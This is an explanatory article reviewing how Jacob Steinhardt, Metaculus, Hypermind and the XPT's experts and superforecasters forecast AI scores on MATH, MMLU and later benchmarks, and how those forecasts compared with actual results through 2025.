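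Steinhardt called his reasoning on MATH "good but not great". He had named most of the sources of improvement and thought he had been roughly right about their size. But he had left out the growth in training data, and he had forgotten that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. This one had less mathematical training. He had also considered better chain-of-thought, but he was thinking mainly of better prompts, not of training a model on its own solutions.

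The largest possible gain he identified was from a better way of choosing among solutions, which he thought could easily add 8 points. The step-by-step reward model added 8.6, so he was right about the size. But he had doubted that anyone would seriously try a reward model on MATH within the year, or that it would work well, and he was wrong on both counts. This was his best quantitative prediction about a specific method, but the method didn't contribute to the official result.

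### How well his reasoning on MMLU held up

Steinhardt had expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from better general-purpose language models, and it did. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with no special training for MMLU, after seeing only five sample questions with answers. It used neither chain-of-thought nor a way to look up facts, which Steinhardt had listed as possible improvements. He rated his reasoning about MMLU "fairly good" but admitted that he had probably underestimated the effect of scaling.

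Steinhardt had also expected someone to combine Chinchilla's general knowledge with Minerva's mathematical training. It is unclear whether GPT-4 counts as such a combination. He guessed that GPT-4's training data contained more mathematics than Chinchilla's. OpenAI confirms it added the MATH and GSM8K problems, but says they were a tiny part of the training.

His numerical assumptions held up less well than his general explanation. He had assumed that progress on MMLU would slow to 75% of its earlier pace of 1.2 points a month, but the record rose by 18.9 points in the 15 months between Chinchilla and the deadline, or about 1.3 a month. His median was still fairly close because double counting had raised it by about 3 points. Without that second mistake, GPT-4's score would have been just above his middle 50%.

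The official record may also understate how high models could have scored. Steinhardt noted that several published techniques would probably have raised GPT-4's MMLU score, but nobody had formally reported trying them. He concluded that forecasters should allow for gains that are available but unused, and for training methods that companies keep to themselves.

### Two results from one model

Both results fell within the middle half of Steinhardt's forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster would achieve this a quarter of the time if the two questions were independent, and half the time if they were completely dependent. The true figure is probably closer to half, because both scores depended on OpenAI releasing GPT-4 before the deadline.

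If OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months later, Steinhardt could have looked too optimistic on both benchmarks. The best earlier MMLU score that OpenAI lists is 75.2%, at about his 21st percentile. It came from Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM with further training on a wide range of tasks. Google also published its newer PaLM 2 in May 2023, so the MMLU record without GPT-4 would have been at least 75.2%. On MATH, the scores above Minerva's 50.3% in the work of Lightman's and Zhou's groups all came from GPT-4. Without it, the record would probably have stayed at 50.3%, below Steinhardt's 10th percentile of 55%.

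The two questions were partly separate tests, because GPT-4 alone did not break the MATH record. As Steinhardt pointed out, the record also required giving the model more mathematical training and sampling many solutions. The highest earlier score that Zhou and colleagues cite for GPT-4 is 53.9%, from a method that feeds the model's previous answers back to it as hints. If Lightman and colleagues had published five weeks later, that score would probably have been the official MATH result, and it too would have fallen below Steinhardt's 10th percentile.

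## How other forecasters did, in 2023 and on the later dates

Metaculus users and Hypermind's paid participants also forecast the June 2023 scores. Steinhardt noted their medians when he published his own forecasts on July 17, 2022. The actual records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

| Forecaster | MATH median (%) | Error (points) | MMLU median (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73 | +3.4 | 82 | −4.4 |
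| Metaculus | 74 | +4.4 | close to 82 | about −4 |
| Hypermind | 64.1 | −5.5 | 72.5 | −13.9 |

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Its MATH median was a point further from the result than his, so on medians alone it did better only if its MMLU median was above 83. That is possible, because he described the Metaculus forecasts as a bit more optimistic than his own, but a difference this small on two questions doesn't show who is the better forecaster. The forecasts also weren't independent, because Steinhardt had raised his MATH median from 71 to 73 after looking at Metaculus. Without that change, he would have missed by only 1.4 points.

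### Hypermind's second miss on MMLU

Hypermind accepted forecasts until August 14, four weeks after Steinhardt had published his numbers and reasoning. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he had written that Hypermind's 72.5% looked too low, since a system with the combined strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would already score 74.2%. Even so, the actual score of 86.4% was still far outside the crowd's distribution when the question closed. Hypermind's crowd missed badly on three of its four MATH and MMLU forecasts for 2022 and 2023.

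On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had scored well, even though its July median was further off than his. Its distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. A forecaster who spreads 80% of the probability evenly over 35 points, roughly as Steinhardt did, puts about 2.3% on each point, while one who spreads it over 20 points puts 4%. If the result falls within both ranges, the narrower forecast scores higher.

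The participants probably understood MATH no better than MMLU. Their July medians implied that progress would slow by a similar amount on both, to about 42% of its earlier pace on MATH (a gain of 13.8 points) and 35% on MMLU (a gain of 5 points). Progress on MATH did slow, to 59% of its earlier pace, but progress on MMLU did not.

A Hypermind forecaster offered explanations in the discussion under Steinhardt's review. He thought Hypermind's participants knew less about AI, that the interface for drawing a distribution was poor, and that showing the current record next to the question may have pulled uninformed forecasters towards it. He also asked whether the crowd forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated, but got no answer.

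Old entries are a good explanation for the low MMLU median only if people updated their MATH forecasts and neglected MMLU. In 2021 the crowd had predicted only 63.4% on MMLU for June 2023, which was below the record by the time the new round began. But the old MATH entries were even more out of date, since the crowd had then expected just 52% by 2025. If many of those had remained, a MATH median of 64.1% for 2023 would be hard to explain. People could have updated MATH and not MMLU because Minerva's MATH result got so much attention.

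The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another commenter thought he should have used the information, since the point of a prediction market is to be accurate. A third replied that people who learn something in confidence have a duty not to trade on it.

### The XPT and Steinhardt's ranking

Steinhardt also wanted to compare AI experts with superforecasters, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had forecasts from both. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

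Steinhardt says the XPT asked for MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030, but not 2023. He was writing in August 2023, so he had no results to compare with the forecasts. Instead, he used the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024, which had medians of 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU. He then looked up the probability these gave to a score above each group's 95th percentile. That probability would be 5% if the group's forecast matched the Metaculus one.

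| Group | Chance of exceeding its 95th percentile on MATH | On MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no figure |

The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%. The forecasts differed mainly in the upper tail, where the experts' 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. He attributed this to having practised calibration more than the experts had, since novices tend to make their intervals too narrow.

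Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The comparison between the XPT groups and the top two is the weakest part of this ranking, because Metaculus was judged by its own later forecast. Anyone who had agreed with Metaculus in 2022 was likely to look good by its 2023 forecast, and Steinhardt had deliberately moved his forecasts towards Metaculus's. The 2023 forecast also benefited from nine or ten more months of news, including the release of GPT-4, so a forecast from October 2022 could have been reasonable at the time and still look too low by August 2023.

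The comparison between experts and superforecasters is fairer, since both groups answered the same questions at about the same time. But in the first round they may not have had the same information. Most participants submitted their first forecasts around July, just after Google announced Minerva. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the 50.3% Minerva had already scored, while the experts' forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had failed to predict Minerva, and took this as a sign of poor intuitions. He also acknowledged that they may have run out of time and that the experts may have heard about Minerva sooner. By the final round, at least one participant was citing Minerva's score from Steinhardt's blog as a warning not to underestimate progress, so the final forecasts are the better test.

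The ranking contradicted Steinhardt's impression from 2022 that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suggested as possible reasons that experts who agree to register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't, and that they may think harder about a formal forecast with a small reward than about a question asked in a hallway.

The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of the XPT's experts, across all fields, had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement expect rapid AI progress. Few of the experts were AI specialists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists only five on a question about human-level AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled that many of the others suspected recent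 progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

### The scores in 2024 and 2025

The Metaculus proxy is unnecessary for the later dates because actual results are available. In December 2023 Google reported 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra, and in May 2024 it reported 91.1% on MATH for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% on MATH and about 92% on MMLU in September 2024. The record on each date was at least this high, and these scores can be used to check the Metaculus medians from July 2022.

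| Question | Metaculus median, July 2022 (%) | Score reached by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2024 | 83 | 91.1 |
| MATH, June 2025 | 88 | 94.8 |
| MMLU, June 2024 | 88 | 90.0 |
| MMLU, June 2025 | 93 | about 92 |

Metaculus forecasts for MATH were about 8 points too low for 2024 and at least 7 too low for 2025, but those for MMLU were close in both years. The 93% forecast for MMLU was one of the most accurate in the exercise. Steinhardt had called it particularly interesting because it meant that a single model would match specialists in a wide range of written exams.

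Steinhardt's own 2024 median for MATH was more than 10 points too low, a bigger error than in either of his 2023 medians. The actual score of 91.1% was still below his 95th percentile of 97.5%, so his wide upper tail covered the result. The August 2023 Metaculus forecast that he had used as a proxy was within about 2 points of the actual scores on both benchmarks.

Barnett's separate Metaculus question on MATH resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024. The community's closing median was 95.1%, with the middle half of the forecast between 92.9% and 97.2%. A close forecast was easier to make because OpenAI had published the 94.8% more than three months before the question closed, so by then forecasters only had to judge whether anyone would beat it.

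### How the XPT groups did

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the XPT groups had given to the actual results on four measures of AI progress.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
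| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, which supports Steinhardt's ranking of the two groups, but the misses were smaller than his proxy had suggested. For the benchmark scores, the percentages presumably give the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one. If so, MATH and MMLU both ended up below the superforecasters' 95th percentile, although Metaculus had given a 50% chance that MMLU would exceed that level. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY would put the result only slightly above their median, which is hardly a miss.

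Sources disagree about the date of these scores. Steinhardt wrote that the XPT had asked about 2024, but the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) described the forecasts as being for June 2025. Its summary doesn't give the scores. The percentages fit 2024 better. The experts' median for MATH was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. If they spread their probability evenly between those points, they gave a 21.4% chance to a score of about 89.5% or more. That is close to the 91.1% of May 2024, while they would have given only about a 6% chance to 94.8% or more. This suggests 2024 but isn't conclusive, because the institute may have combined the individual forecasts differently.

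Across all 38 of the tournament's questions with known answers, however, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

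The experts' lead on AI may not have come from better judgement. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate. The climate forecasts came from a different group of experts, who expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were again further off.

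Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. Similarly, Steinhardt's trend estimate for MATH in 2023 was closer to the actual score than his final median forecast.

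### Do forecasters generally underestimate AI?

The AI blog Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that nearly everyone had been too cautious in forecasting the progress of language models. Besides the Hypermind results, it cited surveys of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were fairly well calibrated overall, but their forecasts were too late for language abilities and too early for abilities in games and robotics. Those surveyed in mid-2022 thought a model that could write a high-school history essay was years away, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

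This evidence comes mostly from language models in a period of unusually fast progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined a wider range of questions, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each one, he calculated the result's percentile in the closing Metaculus forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased, results should be equally likely to land at any percentile.

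Across all the questions, the forecasts showed no evidence of bias. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Prieto doubted that all of the questions were good measures of AI progress. The computing questions, for instance, included the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI.

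He also found that the forecasts were generally not very good. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole range would score zero. None of the biggest misses seemed to result from a paper that came out just before the deadline, as Minerva had.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI scores on benchmarks. In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), Metaculus forecasters predicted the best score on the harder questions in QuALITY at the start of 2025. Their median was 80.6, and the official result was 69.7, just below their lower quartile of 71.4.

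Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate overall. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
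| Cybench | cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On Cybench, some had not extended the trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their models could help with cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected companies to compete hard for the top score and bring it close to the maximum.

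These forecasters were unusual. Most had heard about the survey through the publisher's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of the group expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Despite this optimism, their forecasts were slightly too low on average across the four benchmarks with percentage scores. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

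The same people did worse on questions about the wider effects of AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Their revenue forecast was too low, the opposite of the errors Prieto found outside benchmarks.
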